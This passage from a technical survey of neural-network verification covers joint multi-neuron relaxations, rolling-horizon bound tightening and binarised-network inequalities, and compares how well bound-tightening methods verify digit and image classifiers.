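A partition ignores all relations between neurons in different groups. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) lets the groups overlap, so one neuron can belong to several groups. Each group usually contains three to five neurons. To limit the number of groups, *PRIMA* first divides the layer into sets, then chooses groups within each set so that any two groups share no more than a fixed number of neurons. For example, dividing 100 neurons into ten sets of ten reduces the possible groups of three from 161,700 to 1,200, and the limit on overlap reduces them further.

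PRIMA replaces the exact convex hull with an approximation that it computes in polynomial time, which lets it process up to 100 times as many groups. On ReLU networks, it verified up to 14% more images than earlier methods. The gains were larger for smooth activation functions, up to 30% for the sigmoid and 34% for tanh. Müller and colleagues also used PRIMA to verify a self-driving network with more than 100,000 neurons within a few minutes. PRIMA is incomplete on its own, but they note that complete verifiers can use its constraints.

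Every added inequality also makes the linear program slower to solve. *ReLU Hull Approximation* (Ma, Li and Bai, 2024) presents a method that produces fewer inequalities. It keeps the lower faces of the hull, which come directly from h ≥ 0 and h ≥ a, and builds each upper face from an edge and a corner of the lower ones. With this method, PRIMA verified a similar number of images in as little as half the time.

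Some input sets relate all neurons at once, so no groups need to be chosen. Suppose the pre-activations of n neurons lie in a ball of radius 1 around zero. Their absolute values add up to at most √n on the ball, but can add up to n on the surrounding box. By the identity used for the diamond, the sum of the outputs is then at most half the sum of the pre-activations plus √n/2. Separate triangles give the same bound with n/2 in place of √n/2. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) uses this kind of relation in bound propagation and proves that it can improve the relaxation by a factor of at most √n, which is about 1.4 for two neurons.

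### Which states can occur together

A pair can also have a logical relation, for example that the second neuron is always inactive when the first is active. The running example has no such dependency, because all four combinations of states occur. It gets one if both neurons have a bias of −1, so that a1 = x1 + x2 − 1 and a2 = x1 − x2 − 1. Each then ranges from −3 to 1 and is unstable. But their sum is 2·x1 − 2, which is never positive, so they cannot both be active. In the MIP, this becomes

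z1 + z2 ≤ 1.

The constraint leaves three cases instead of four. If the solver branches on the first neuron and sets z1 = 1, it can set z2 = 0 without another split. The constraint also tightens the relaxation. Without it, the upper line for each neuron, h ≤ (a + 3)/4, allows h1 + h2 to reach 1.5. With it, h1 ≤ z1 and h2 ≤ z2 give h1 + h2 ≤ 1, which is the exact maximum.

Venus, a MIP-based verifier by Kouvaros and Lomuscio, adds such dependencies as cutting planes during the search and uses them to divide the problem into subproblems that need fewer binary variables (*The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*, 2021). It computes the neurons' bounds separately, by propagating linear functions of the inputs.

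A dependency is simpler than a joint relaxation because it needs only one constraint on two binary variables. But it helps only when some combination of the neurons' states is impossible. In the original running example every combination is possible, so a dependency doesn't help, while the joint inequality lowers the bound on b by 1.

### Joint relaxations for a few selected neurons

*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) limits the number of groups the most. Its method starts with DeepPoly's bounds. If these do not settle the problem, it selects two or three unstable neurons from one layer and computes joint inequalities only for them.

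The method adapts a branching rule to choose which neurons to relax jointly. A neuron worth splitting into cases has a relaxation that is too loose, so relaxing it jointly with other neurons should also help. The method fixes each unstable neuron as active and then as inactive, computes linear bounds on the network's output for both states, and scores the neuron by how far apart the bounds are. It then selects the highest-scoring neurons from the layer with the highest total score.

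The inequalities have the same form as the joint inequality for the diamond. Each limits a sum of terms h − s·a, where s is the slope of a neuron's upper or lower line and each term has a coefficient of −1, 0 or 1. At least two coefficients must be nonzero, which leaves 4 patterns for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four. Because the number of patterns grows this quickly, Shmuel and Katz stop at three neurons.

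For each pattern, the method looks for the smallest constant that makes the inequality valid. It uses an extended version of INVPROP to compute a bound for every combination of active and inactive neurons, then keeps the loosest bound. In the running example, the sum h1 + h2 − (a1 + a2)/2 equals x1 when both neurons are active, x2 when only the first is, −x2 when only the second is, and −x1 when neither is. All four values are at most 1, so the constant is 1.

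The method then solves linear programs that include the new inequalities to tighten the bounds of other neurons, in one pass forwards through the layers and one backwards. It repeats the whole procedure until the bounds stop improving, up to a maximum of ten times.

Shmuel and Katz added this to the verifier Marabou, but only for the first round of bounds, because repeating it during the search would have taken too long. They compared it with ordinary Marabou, which uses DeepPoly throughout, and with a version that computes joint inequalities for groups in all layers. They tested each version on 344 robustness questions about digit classifiers, with a limit of 235 minutes per question. Several of the networks use the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of replacing them with 0. The last three columns show how many questions each version settled.

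| Activation functions | Questions | DeepPoly only | Selected neurons | Groups in all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5 layers of 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 40 |
| Leaky ReLU, 8 layers of 100 | 100 | 33 | 98 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, 14 layers of 28 | 36 | 26 | 29 | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and maximum | 36 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| ReLU, products and softmax | 36 | 10 | 29 | 36 |
| Leaky ReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 18 | 27 | 18 |
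| Total | 344 | 202 | 301 | 94 |

The version with groups in all layers settled fewer than half as many questions as ordinary Marabou. It grouped only neighbouring unstable neurons rather than all possible pairs, so the number of groups grew in proportion to the size of the network, but even that was too many in most cases. On the network with products and softmax, however, it settled every question, while the selective version failed to settle seven.

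Of the 99 additional questions that the selective version settled, 65 came from the network with eight layers of 100 neurons. Ordinary Marabou was faster on dozens of easier questions, because it did not need the tighter bounds.

The experiment shows the benefit of using few groups more clearly than that of the scoring rule, because Shmuel and Katz did not test a random selection of neurons. In kPoly, random groups did almost as well as selected ones, and Rössig and Petkovic's selection rule did no better than a fixed order. Shmuel and Katz also did not compare their method with kPoly or PRIMA, or use its bounds as big-M coefficients in a MIP.

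## Solve over a few layers at a time

MIP-OBBT gives exact bounds if the solver finishes, but its subproblems grow with every layer. The rolling horizon method keeps the binary variables but limits each subproblem to a window of a few consecutive layers. It tightens each neuron's bounds over one window, then moves the window from the input towards the output. The bounds found so far limit the values that enter the next window.

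In *Divide and Slide* (2020), Huang, Fan and colleagues had already modelled only the last few layers before each neuron. They began with interval bounds, tightened these with linear programs and then added integer variables for selected neurons, layer by layer. Zhao and colleagues instead keep all the binary variables in the window from the start.

### The subproblem and the sequence of windows

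Write a(i) for the pre-activations of layer i and h(i) for its outputs, with h(0) as the network's input. The subproblem for neuron k in layer t, with a window that starts after layer s, is:

maximise or minimise a_k(t)

subject to

a(i) = W(i)·h(i−1) + β(i), for i = s+1, …, t,

h(i) = ReLU(a(i)), for i = s+1, …, t−1,

and the bounds already known for h(s), …, h(t−1) and a(s+1), …, a(t).

The solver treats h(s) as a free point in a box. The model includes nothing before layer s, so the box provides the only information about the earlier layers.

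The window length H is the largest number of weighted-sum layers that a subproblem may contain. For layer t, the window starts at s = t − H, or at the input if t is smaller than H. In a network with five layers, the last of which has no ReLU, this gives the following pairs (s, t):

| Layer being tightened | H = 2 | H = 3 | H = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| 3 | (1, 3) | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
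| 4 | (2, 4) | (1, 4) | (0, 4) |

Layer 1 needs no solver because interval arithmetic is exact there when the inputs form a box. With H = 4, every window reaches the input, so the procedure is ordinary MIP-OBBT. With H = 1, the solver would only maximise one weighted sum over a box, which gives the interval bound.

Each new bound helps later windows, either as a side of the box if a window starts at the neuron's layer or as a big-M coefficient if that layer lies inside the window.

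### Why the bounds stay valid

The bounds can be proved valid by induction over the windows. The procedure starts from interval bounds, which are valid. Suppose all the bounds known so far are valid, and take any allowed input. Running the network on it gives a value for every neuron, and these values satisfy every constraint of the next subproblem. The equations hold because the network computes them, and the bounds hold by assumption. The true pre-activation of the neuron being bounded is therefore feasible, so it lies between the subproblem's minimum and maximum, and the new bounds are valid too.

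The box at the start of a window usually contains points that no input produces. These points can loosen the resulting bounds but can't make them invalid. The bounds also remain valid if the solver stops early, as long as the procedure uses the dual bound.

However, the induction requires every bound to be valid. If rounding or a programming error makes one bound slightly too tight, later windows may exclude real inputs, so the bounds computed from those windows can also be wrong.

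Each neuron's subproblem includes the neuron's existing bounds as constraints, so solving over a window of layers can never loosen them.

### The same number of problems, but smaller ones

The rolling horizon solves as many subproblems as full MIP-OBBT, but they are smaller. A window of length H contains at most H − 1 layers of ReLUs. With H = 3 and ten layers of 100 neurons, no subproblem has more than 200 binary variables, compared with up to 900 for full MIP-OBBT.

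For a fixed width and window length, each additional layer adds the same number of problems of the same maximum size, so Sosnin and Tsay describe the time as growing linearly with depth, compared with exponentially for full OBBT. But 200 binary variables still allow 2^200 cases, and the time for one window can grow exponentially with the width of the layers and with H, so the solver may not finish even when the window is short.

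### What a window forgets

In the running example, if the window contains only the last weighted sum, the solver maximises h1 + h2 − 2.5 over the square [0, 2] × [0, 2]. The result is 1.5, the same as the interval bound, because the square includes points where h1 + h2 is greater than 2, which no input can produce. A window of length 2 reaches back to the input and gives the exact bound, −0.5.

We now insert a layer that copies h. Its pre-activations are c1 = h1 and c2 = h2, its outputs are g1 = ReLU(c1) and g2 = ReLU(c2), and the last neuron receives b = g1 + g2 − 2.5. Since h1 and h2 are never negative, g1 = h1 and g2 = h2, so b still ranges from −2.5 to −0.5. But a window of length 2 now starts at h, so it again uses only the square and gives an upper bound of 1.5. A window of length 3 is needed to reach the input and recover the upper bound of −0.5.

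The copying layer adds no binary variables, because c1 and c2 each have bounds of 0 and 2, so both neurons are provably active. The window of length 3 is therefore no harder to search than the window of length 2 was before. The number of layers is only a rough measure of a window's difficulty, and a program could extend its windows further back through layers that are mostly stable.

The example also shows that a short window with binary variables can be looser than a relaxation of the whole network. Linear bound propagation adds no error at the copying layer and still gives 0.5, as does LP-OBBT. Neither approach is always tighter, so it makes sense to combine them. Sosnin and Tsay suggest starting with linear bound propagation, which would also make the subproblems faster to solve. In the example, the window of length 2 would then return 0.5 rather than 1.5, because solving a window cannot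 loosen the bound it starts from. Zhao and colleagues started their windows from interval bounds instead.

### How long the window has to be

Zhao and colleagues tested the window length on instance 48, a VNN-COMP problem about a digit classifier. The network has five layers, four of them with 256 ReLUs each. They tested only one problem because solving the subproblems to optimality took a lot of computation.

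With H = 2, the method proved no neurons stable in the third and fourth ReLU layers. With H = 3, it proved almost as many neurons stable as full OBBT. For the third layer, the contrast is the same as in the copying-layer example, because a window of length 2 starts from the box around the first layer's outputs, while a window of length 3 reaches back to the image.

The near-tie between H = 3 and full OBBT is weaker evidence than it may seem, because in a five-layer network the two procedures solve the same kind of subproblem in every layer except the fourth. There, the shorter window leaves out the first layer, which reduces the maximum number of binary variables from 768 to 512.

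The same is true of the lengths that Zhao and colleagues chose for the rest of the benchmark. They set H to 2 for networks with three layers, 3 for five layers and 5 for seven. Under their rule for placing windows, the three-layer networks get the same windows as in full OBBT, and the windows for the seven-layer networks differ only at the last ReLU layer. The results show that dropping one layer from the last window worsens the results only slightly, but not that a window of length 3 would be enough in a network with ten or twenty layers.

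The time limit affected the running time more. Zhao and colleagues stopped each subproblem after 30 seconds because many bounds hardly improved after that. They used 512 processor threads, two for each neuron, so computing both bounds for a layer took at most a minute.

On instance 48, removing the limit did not noticeably change the number of stable neurons. But tightening the third and fourth layers then took more than four hours with H = 3 and with full OBBT, and Zhao and colleagues had to give each problem 24 threads instead of two. The limit may have made so little difference because a solver can often determine a neuron's sign long before it can prove the exact maximum.

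Under a time limit, the smaller problems may even give tighter bounds. In Grimstad and Andersson's tests, the smaller problems gave slightly tighter bounds on average over the whole benchmark.

### What "layer-wise OBBT" contains

Sosnin and Tsay use a rolling horizon, which they call layer-wise OBBT, for neural networks that control physical systems. They describe each subproblem as finding the range of a single layer's output from bounds on its input. If "layer" meant one weighted sum, this would be a window of length 1, and after the first layer it could only reproduce the interval bounds.

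Sosnin and Tsay's results rule out that reading. One of their two network types has a single hidden layer of 60 neurons, and they state that layer-wise OBBT and MIP-OBBT are equivalent for this type. MIP-OBBT bounds the output with a model that contains the hidden layer's weighted sums, its ReLUs and the output's weighted sums. The layer-wise subproblem must therefore contain all three, which makes it a window of length 2 in Zhao and colleagues' terms.

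The window must also keep the binary variables, since relaxing them would not give the same bounds. On these networks, LP-OBBT over the big-M relaxation gave an average output range of 30.35, compared with 28.76 for MIP-OBBT.

Results for the networks with six hidden layers of ten neurons support the same conclusion. Their layer-wise output bounds were about a quarter as wide as the interval bounds. This evidence is less conclusive because the input set is not a box, and an optimisation method can use that to tighten the bounds somewhat in the first layer alone.

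### Skip connections

The window is simple to define when each layer receives values only from the layer before it. With a skip connection, a layer also receives values from a layer further back, which may be before the start of the window.

The induction still works if every value that enters the window from outside has valid bounds. Values then enter at several points instead of one. However, the model treats the values at different points as independent, even though they all depend on the same network input.

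Suppose a neuron in the running example receives d = h1 + h2 − x1, with x1 arriving through a skip connection. Since h1 + h2 equals x1 plus the larger of |x1| and |x2|, d equals the larger of |x1| and |x2| and always lies between 0 and 1. A window that starts at h has to treat x1 as a variable in [−1, 1] independent of h1 and h2, so it returns the range from −1 to 5.

For networks with skip connections, Zhao and colleagues propose using breadth-first search to trace connections back from layer t and find the layers that a window should include. Their experiments used only networks without skip connections, so the proposal remains untested. Finding a shortest path would not be enough, because it can follow a skip connection past layers that also affect the result. The window has to contain every connection between its entrances and the neuron, or else any value that arrives through an omitted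 connection has to be bounded.

Skip connections appear in control problems even if the network has none. The system's next state depends on both its current state and the controller's action. Sosnin and Tsay therefore join several time steps into one deep network, with skip connections that carry the state forward.

A made-up system with one state variable shows how a window can lose precision at the boundary between two steps. The next state is x + u, where x is the current state and u = −x/2 is the action. The state halves at every step, so a starting range of [−1, 1] shrinks to [−0.0625, 0.0625] after four steps. If each step treats x and u as independent, the bounds allow the action to push the state away from zero, and the range grows by half each time, reaching about [−5.06, 5.06] after four steps. A window that spans the whole step from x to the next state avoids this error.

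### Passing on more than a box

Short windows lose precision because they pass on only intervals. In the running example, adding the inequality h1 + h2 ≤ 2 to the box would be enough to prevent this loss. A window containing only the last weighted sum would then return −0.5, and the copying layer could pass the same inequality on to the next window.

*On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (Kim and Luedtke, 2025) applies this idea to binarised networks. The weights in such a network are −1, 0 or 1, and each hidden neuron outputs 1 if its weighted sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. The integer program for verifying such a network also has big-M constraints and a poor relaxation.

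Their method describes each layer's possible outputs with a set of simple inequalities, then uses these to derive inequalities for the next layer. Each subproblem covers one layer and has no big-M constraints, because the neurons' outputs do not appear in it. The method is valid by the same induction as before, with the inequalities in place of the box.

The simplest inequalities fix a neuron's output at 0 or 1. The output is always 0 if the neuron's largest possible weighted sum is below the threshold, and always 1 if its smallest possible sum is at or above the threshold. If the previous layer's description only fixes neurons, we can compute both sums without a solver, again by interval arithmetic. For the largest sum, we set each free input to 1 if its weight is positive and to 0 if its weight is negative, and for the smallest we do the opposite.

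The gain over interval arithmetic comes from inequalities for pairs. For two neurons with outputs p and q, there are four candidates:

- p + q ≤ 1, so they are never both 1.
- p + q ≥ 1, so they are never both 0.
- p ≤ q, so p is 1 only if q is.
- q ≤ p, the reverse.

To test the first candidate, the method maximises p's weighted sum subject to q's sum reaching its threshold. If the maximum is below p's threshold, the inequality is valid.

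For example, let the previous layer have the outputs v1, v2 and v3. Suppose p is 1 when v1 + v2 ≥ 2, and q is 1 when v3 − v1 ≥ 1. If q is 1, then v1 must be 0, so v1 + v2 is at most 1 and p is 0. The inequality p + q ≤ 1 is therefore valid. If a neuron in the next layer outputs 1 only when p + q ≥ 2, the method can use this inequality to fix the neuron at 0. Interval arithmetic could not, because it bounds p and q separately, and each can be 1.

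A layer of 100 neurons has 19,800 candidates, so Kim and Luedtke avoid testing most of them. They run known inputs through the network and discard any candidate that one of the resulting outputs violates. They then use the same outputs to rank the remaining candidates by how likely each seems to hold, test them in that order, and stop after 100 failures in a row.

The method first fixes neurons with the test that needs no solver and runs the main solver on the problem without branching. It looks for pairs and tries again to fix more neurons only if this first phase does not settle the property.

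Kim and Luedtke compared four versions on 445 problems about nine digit classifiers, allowing an hour for each problem. The version in the second row uses inequalities that describe the tightest relaxation of each neuron separately. Times and case counts are geometric means.

| Added to the integer program | Time to find inequalities | Verification time | Cases explored | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
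| Nothing | 0 s | 211.7 s | 9,228 | 376 |
| Tightest single-neuron relaxation | 10.8 s | 258.9 s | 9,501 | 370 |
| Fixed neurons | 7.0 s | 40.6 s | 78 | 388 |
| Fixed neurons and pairs | 15.2 s | 25.5 s | 7.3 | 431 |

Most of the time saved came from fixing neurons, while adding pairs accounted for most of the additional problems solved. Pairs helped most in deep networks. In the largest network, which had four hidden layers, fixing neurons reduced the relaxation gap from 180% to 109%, and adding pairs reduced it to 14%. The average perturbation that the solver could prove harmless, measured as the total change over all pixels, rose from 2.17 to 2.34 with fixed neurons and to 3.88 with pairs added.

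In another test on one network, Kim and Luedtke limited the change in each pixel separately. Fixing neurons did not help there, but pairs raised the average limit from 0.026 to 0.032. The experiments compared only integer programs and did not include the Boolean satisfiability solvers that many verifiers for binarised networks use.

Pairs of binary outputs are easy to handle because only four inequalities are worth testing for each pair. ReLU outputs are continuous, so there are infinitely many candidate inequalities, and a method also has to choose the coefficients. In the running example, OBBT2 from the previous section would find the right coefficients, because its constraint 2·h1 + 2·h2 ≤ 4 is the condition that the box lacks.

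### Keeping the layers and choosing the binary variables

A window saves computation by leaving out layers, but it still has a binary variable for every unstable neuron in the layers that remain. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (Liao, Genest and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps the layers but uses binary variables for only a few important ReLUs and relaxes the others. It computes bounds neuron by neuron from input to output, and the search for each bound is exponential only in the number of ReLUs with binary variables.

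To choose the ReLUs, they first solve the linear program in which every ReLU is relaxed. They use its solution to give each unstable neuron a score, which estimates how much the bound could improve if the neuron had a binary variable. They prove that the score never underestimates this improvement, so a neuron with a low score can safely stay relaxed. An earlier method that selected neurons by their outgoing weights needed about six times as many binary variables for the same accuracy.

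In the version of the running example with the copying layer, only the two neurons in the first layer are unstable. Giving both binary variables yields −0.5, however many copying layers follow. Giving only one a binary variable yields 0.5, the same as LP-OBBT.

Like Zhao and colleagues, Liao and colleagues found that the theoretically looser method gave tighter bounds in practice. A model with all the binary variables would be more accurate given enough time, but the partial models did better under every reasonable time limit they tried.

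The partial models are used only on images that α,β-CROWN leaves undecided after a short run. On six classifiers that were not trained to be easy to verify, α,β-CROWN alone left 20% to 58% of the images undecided, even with 2,000 seconds per image. Adding the partial models reduced this to 8% to 15% and took 46 to 417 seconds per image on average.

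## What tighter bounds did for image classifiers

Researchers judge neuron bounds by five main measures: average width, the number of stable neurons, the LP bound of the final problem, the number of problems decided, and the total time including tightening. Any of these can improve without verification getting much easier.

### What each measure can hide

The width of a neuron's bounds, u − l, depends on the scale of the weights. In the running example, if we divide the weights of a1 and a2 by 10 and multiply b's weights on h1 and h2 by 10, the network still computes the same function, but the intervals for a1 and a2 shrink from a width of 4 to 0.4. With interval bounds, the average width of the three neurons falls from 4 to 1.6, yet the relaxation allows the same values of b as before.

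Plate, Hahn and colleagues tested this kind of rescaling on 360 trained networks. The average width fell to 39% of its original value, but solving time fell only to 94%. LP-OBBT, which they tested on 1,080 networks, reduced the average width only to 54% but cut solving time to 57%.

The number of stable neurons does not depend on scale, but it does not measure how loose the bounds on the unstable neurons are. In the same study, training with the weakest l1 penalty raised the share of stable neurons by 21 percentage points and cut solving time to 28% of the baseline. A penalty 100 times stronger raised the share by only 12 points but cut solving time to 11%, probably in part because it made the bounds much narrower.

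The LP bound is the lowest output of the relaxed network given all the neuron bounds. Unlike the average width, it weights each neuron's error by its effect on the output. A positive LP bound proves the property without branching. Negative values are harder to interpret, because a solver still has to branch whether the bound is −1,000 or −500, and because the property may be false. A few very negative values can also dominate an average.

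The number of problems decided is the measure closest to what a user cares about, but it depends on the time limit. LP-OBBT saved Plate and colleagues' solver a lot of time but raised the number of problems solved within the limit only from 911 to 912. Total time shows such savings, but it depends on the hardware and on how an average counts problems that timed out.

### Five methods on the same digit classifiers

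Zhao and colleagues report all five measures for one set of problems, the mnist_fc benchmark from VNN-COMP. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) describes three digit classifiers in the benchmark, with two, four and six hidden layers of 256 ReLUs. Each classifier is paired with 15 images and two limits on the change per pixel, 0.03 and 0.05, which makes 90 problems. The auto_LiRPA library returned errors on five of them when computing α-CROWN bounds, so Zhao and colleagues compared the methods on the other 85.

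For each problem, they computed bounds with one of five methods and passed the resulting MIP to Gurobi, a commercial solver. The solver only had to find the sign of the minimum. Tightening the bounds and solving the MIP had a combined limit of 20 minutes. The table gives averages per problem, except for the number of problems decided, which includes those where the solver found a counterexample.

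| Method | Unstable neurons | Width | LP bound | Problems decided | Tightening | Solving | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 634 | 2,028 | −25,232 | 37 | 3.5 s | 709 s | 712 s |
| CROWN | 302 | 96 | −1,169 | 62 | 3.5 s | 346 s | 349 s |
| α-CROWN | 269 | 54 | −578 | 61 | 4.9 s | 341 s | 346 s |
| MIP-OBBT | 102 | 12.9 | −0.64 | 79 | 121 s | 81 s | 202 s |
| Rolling horizon | 102 | 12.4 | −24.8 | 80 | 90 s | 65 s | 155 s |

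The stable and unstable neurons add up to an average of 756 per problem, which matches the size of the networks without their first hidden layer. In that layer, interval bounds are exact, so the methods cannot differ. Of the 654 neurons that the rolling horizon proved stable, 622 were inactive and so contribute nothing to later layers.

Replacing interval arithmetic with CROWN let the solver decide 25 more problems without measurably increasing the computation time. Switching from CROWN to α-CROWN nearly halved the width of the neuron bounds and the LP bound and made 32 more neurons stable, but the solver decided one fewer problem. With the rolling horizon, it decided 19 more problems than with α-CROWN.

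Timeouts account for much of the total times. The solver ran out of time on 24 problems with α-CROWN bounds and on 5 with rolling-horizon bounds. If each timeout counts as 1,200 seconds, timeouts account for 339 of the 346 seconds for α-CROWN and 71 of the 155 for the rolling horizon. The problems that each method decided would then average about 10 seconds for α-CROWN and 90 seconds for the rolling horizon.

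The 2.2-fold speed-up that Zhao and colleagues report over the CROWN-based methods therefore comes from the hard problems. On easy ones, the time spent on tightening is mostly wasted. Their plot of problems decided against time shows the same pattern, with the fast methods ahead at first and the two OBBT methods overtaking them later. (They also put the speed-up of the rolling horizon over MIP-OBBT at 1.25, but the times in the table give 1.31.)

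Three of the problems they solved had been difficult for leading complete verifiers. The rolling horizon took less than five minutes to solve one of them, instance 48, which no complete verifier in the competition had solved.

Even so, a MIP with tight bounds was not clearly a better verifier overall. In the 2022 competition, α,β-CROWN decided 84 of the 90 mnist_fc problems within time limits of two to five minutes. If Zhao and colleagues used the same images, it decided at least 79 of their 85 problems.

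### Why the rolling horizon can match full MIP-OBBT

With unlimited time, the rolling horizon could not give tighter bounds than full MIP-OBBT. With the chosen window lengths, the two methods differ only in the last hidden layer of the two deeper networks. There, the limit of 30 seconds per subproblem can favour the rolling horizon's smaller models, because the solver may not have time to use the extra information in the full models.

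Over all 85 problems, the rolling horizon proved only about 27 more neurons stable, and its bounds were only 4% narrower on average. Differences this small could be chance, since a solver stopped by a time limit does not always stop at the same point.

Liao and colleagues tested the effect of time limits more cleanly. They compared a full model of a layer, which kept every binary variable, with partial models that kept only a few, using identical bounds on all earlier layers. After about 21 seconds, the full model gave an average width of 3.35, while a partial model with six binary variables gave 2.80. The full model needed 407 seconds to reach 2.80. The partial models relax neurons instead of leaving out layers, but their advantage has the same cause.

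The average LP bound in Zhao and colleagues' table shows the opposite, at −24.8 for the rolling horizon and −0.64 for full MIP-OBBT. They do not explain the difference, but a few problems could account for all of it. Lowering the LP bound of a single problem by about 2,050 would lower the average over 85 problems by 24. Values of that size are plausible, since the average with α-CROWN bounds was −578.

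The affected neurons are also in the last hidden layer, which feeds the output directly. A loose bound on a neuron with a large output weight can lower the LP bound a lot while barely changing the average width. The rolling horizon could therefore have slightly narrower bounds on average but a much worse average LP bound. It still decided one more problem than full MIP-OBBT.

### 512 CPU threads against one GPU

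The tightening times in the table come from different hardware. Zhao and colleagues computed the interval, CROWN and α-CROWN bounds on a single V100 GPU, but used 512 CPU threads for the two OBBT methods.

At that size, 90 seconds of tightening uses up to 12.8 thread-hours per problem. On a workstation with 16 threads, the same work could take up to 48 minutes, more than twice the limit for the whole problem. The true figure is probably lower, because some threads finish early and wait for the others. A shorter limit per subproblem would also save time but would loosen the bounds.

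The number of unstable neurons and the width of the bounds show what a large amount of computation can achieve, but the total times show which method is faster only for someone with a similar cluster. A comparison that gave both methods equal compute would also have to let the GPU keep working after the first five seconds, for example on a branch-and-bound search.

### Networks where linear programs come close

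Badilla and colleagues viewed bounds that take little compute more favourably. Their 96 digit classifiers covered every combination of four architectures, two types of regularisation (l1 and l2, which penalises squared weights), three penalty strengths and four pruning thresholds. In the last layer, LP-OBBT's bounds were mostly close to MIP-OBBT's.

They measured the difference between the two bounds relative to the size of the MIP bound. A weakness of this measure is that it depends on the bias. In the running example, the LP bound for b is 0.5 and the exact bound is −0.5, a relative difference of 2. If the bias were 7.5 instead of −2.5, the bounds would be 10.5 and 9.5 and the relative difference only about 0.1, although the error would still be 1. The measure also does not show whether the sign of a bound changes, and the signs of a neuron's bounds determine whether it is stable.

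LP-OBBT was much faster than the MIP version, and its running time varied less between networks. Stronger penalties and heavier pruning shortened the MIP runs more than the LP runs. Linear programs saved the most time in the deeper networks under l1 regularisation and in the shallower ones under l2.

Badilla and colleagues then used the bounds for verification. They tested one l1-regularised and pruned network of each architecture on one image of each digit, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.18. The solver had an hour to find the allowed image that most favoured a wrong label. They compared MIP bounds, LP bounds and the norm bound, which gives all neurons in a layer the same interval. The hour did not include the time spent tightening the bounds, because one set of bounds may be reused for many problems.

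The solver solved the most problems to optimality with MIP bounds, followed by LP bounds and then the norm bound. But LP bounds did best overall at bringing the solver to within 1% of the optimum, and even the norm bound was enough for that in the shallower networks. LP bounds did better than MIP bounds in a network with two layers of 800 neurons, while MIP bounds did best in the deepest networks.

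A lead for LP bounds is surprising when the time spent on tightening is not counted, because MIP bounds are normally at least as tight. The likely cause is that small changes in the coefficients can make the solver search a different sequence of cases, and ten problems per network are too few to average this out.

Badilla and colleagues recommend LP bounds as a rule of thumb. They also suggest a hybrid that uses the norm bound in the first layers, linear programs in the middle and MIPs in the deepest layers. Interval arithmetic would be better for the first layers, since it is never looser than the norm bound.

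### Why the two studies disagree

The two results are compatible in principle, because Zhao and colleagues did not test LP-OBBT. They treat it as equivalent to α-CROWN, but LP-OBBT is never looser and can be tighter, so it might have achieved part of the reduction in width from 54 to 12.9.

Liao and colleagues measured how much binary variables could still tighten the bounds on a digit classifier with five layers of 100 neurons, when each pixel could change by up to 0.026. They bounded the third-layer neurons using different numbers of binary variables.

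| Binary variables | Time | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear program) | 2.6 s | 1.76 |
| 10 | 22.5 s | 1.37 |
| 21 | 47.6 s | 1.13 |
| 29 | 373 s | 1.00 |
| 116 (all) | 3,300 s | 0.895 |

By only the third layer, the LP bounds were about twice as wide as those from the full model. In Badilla and colleagues' experiment, a factor of two was the worst case and occurred in a ten-layer network. The first factor compares widths and the second compares single bounds, so they are not quite the same quantity, but depth alone still cannot explain the disagreement. Depth does matter within each type of network, and Badilla and colleagues also found MIP bounds most useful in their deepest networks.

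Training is a better explanation. Regularisation kept the weights small in all 96 of Badilla and colleagues' networks, and pruning removed some of the smallest weights. Liao and colleagues deliberately chose networks that were not trained to be easy to verify. Salman and colleagues' results support this explanation, since the MIP solver's lead over the best linear program shrank from 17 percentage points with ordinary training to 3 with training that made the relaxation tight.

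Training can strongly affect how easy an image classifier is to verify. In Liao and colleagues' tests, α,β-CROWN decided every image, in an average of two seconds, for a classifier with 107,496 ReLUs that had been trained to be easy to verify. It left half of the images undecided for a classifier with only 500 ReLUs. The training that made the large network easy to verify also reduced its accuracy, which was 29%.

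The input region may also contribute. Badilla and colleagues seem to have computed one set of bounds per network, valid for every possible image, while Zhao and colleagues computed new bounds for the small neighbourhood of each image. Bounds for all images are much larger, so the same error can look small relative to them. They may also be too loose around any single image to show how much tight bounds help. Neither study varied the region alone, so the size of this effect is unknown.

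Badilla and colleagues did not count the time spent tightening bounds, and Zhao and colleagues spread it over 512 threads. Both choices favour MIP bounds, so neither explains why Badilla and colleagues preferred LP bounds.

The tasks were different, however. Zhao and colleagues' solver only had to determine the sign of the minimum, so it could stop once it had a positive LP bound. Badilla and colleagues' solver had to find the optimum itself, which can take a long search even with good bounds.

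### Harder classifiers with fewer threads

The clearest evidence that tight bounds can be worth the time they take to compute comes from Liao and colleagues' comparison of three verifiers on six hard classifiers. The first was α,β-CROWN with a limit of 2,000 seconds. The second, refined β-CROWN, uses full MIPs to compute very accurate bounds for the early neurons before starting a branch-and-bound search. The third was their own combination of α,β-CROWN and partial models. The table shows the share of images left undecided and the average time per image.

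| Classifier | α,β-CROWN | Refined β-CROWN | Partial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 5 layers of 100 | 50% (1,026 s) | 13% (92 s) | 13% (46 s) |
| Digits, 5 layers of 200 | 46% (930 s) | 9% (80 s) | 8% (71 s) |
| Digits, 8 layers of 100 | 58% (1,163 s) | 21% (102 s) | 15% (61 s) |
| Digits, 8 layers of 200 | 54% (1,083 s) | 16% (83 s) | 8% (78 s) |
| Digits, 6 layers of 500 | 50% (1,002 s) | too large | 10% (402 s) |
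| Colour photographs, convolutional | 20% (373 s) | too large | 11% (417 s) |

On the first four networks, Refined β-CROWN left far fewer images undecided than α,β-CROWN and took about a tenth of the time. Both use the same kind of search, so most of this advantage must come from the bounds. But full MIPs become too slow as networks grow, and Liao and colleagues put the limit of this approach at about 2,000 ReLUs.

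More search time helped much less than better bounds. On the first network, raising α,β-CROWN's time limit from 30 to 2,000 seconds reduced the undecided share only from 55% to 50%. A MIP of the full network with a time limit of 10,000 seconds verified 40% of the images, the same as α,β-CROWN. The partial models verified 77%, and attacks showed that no verifier could verify more than 90%.

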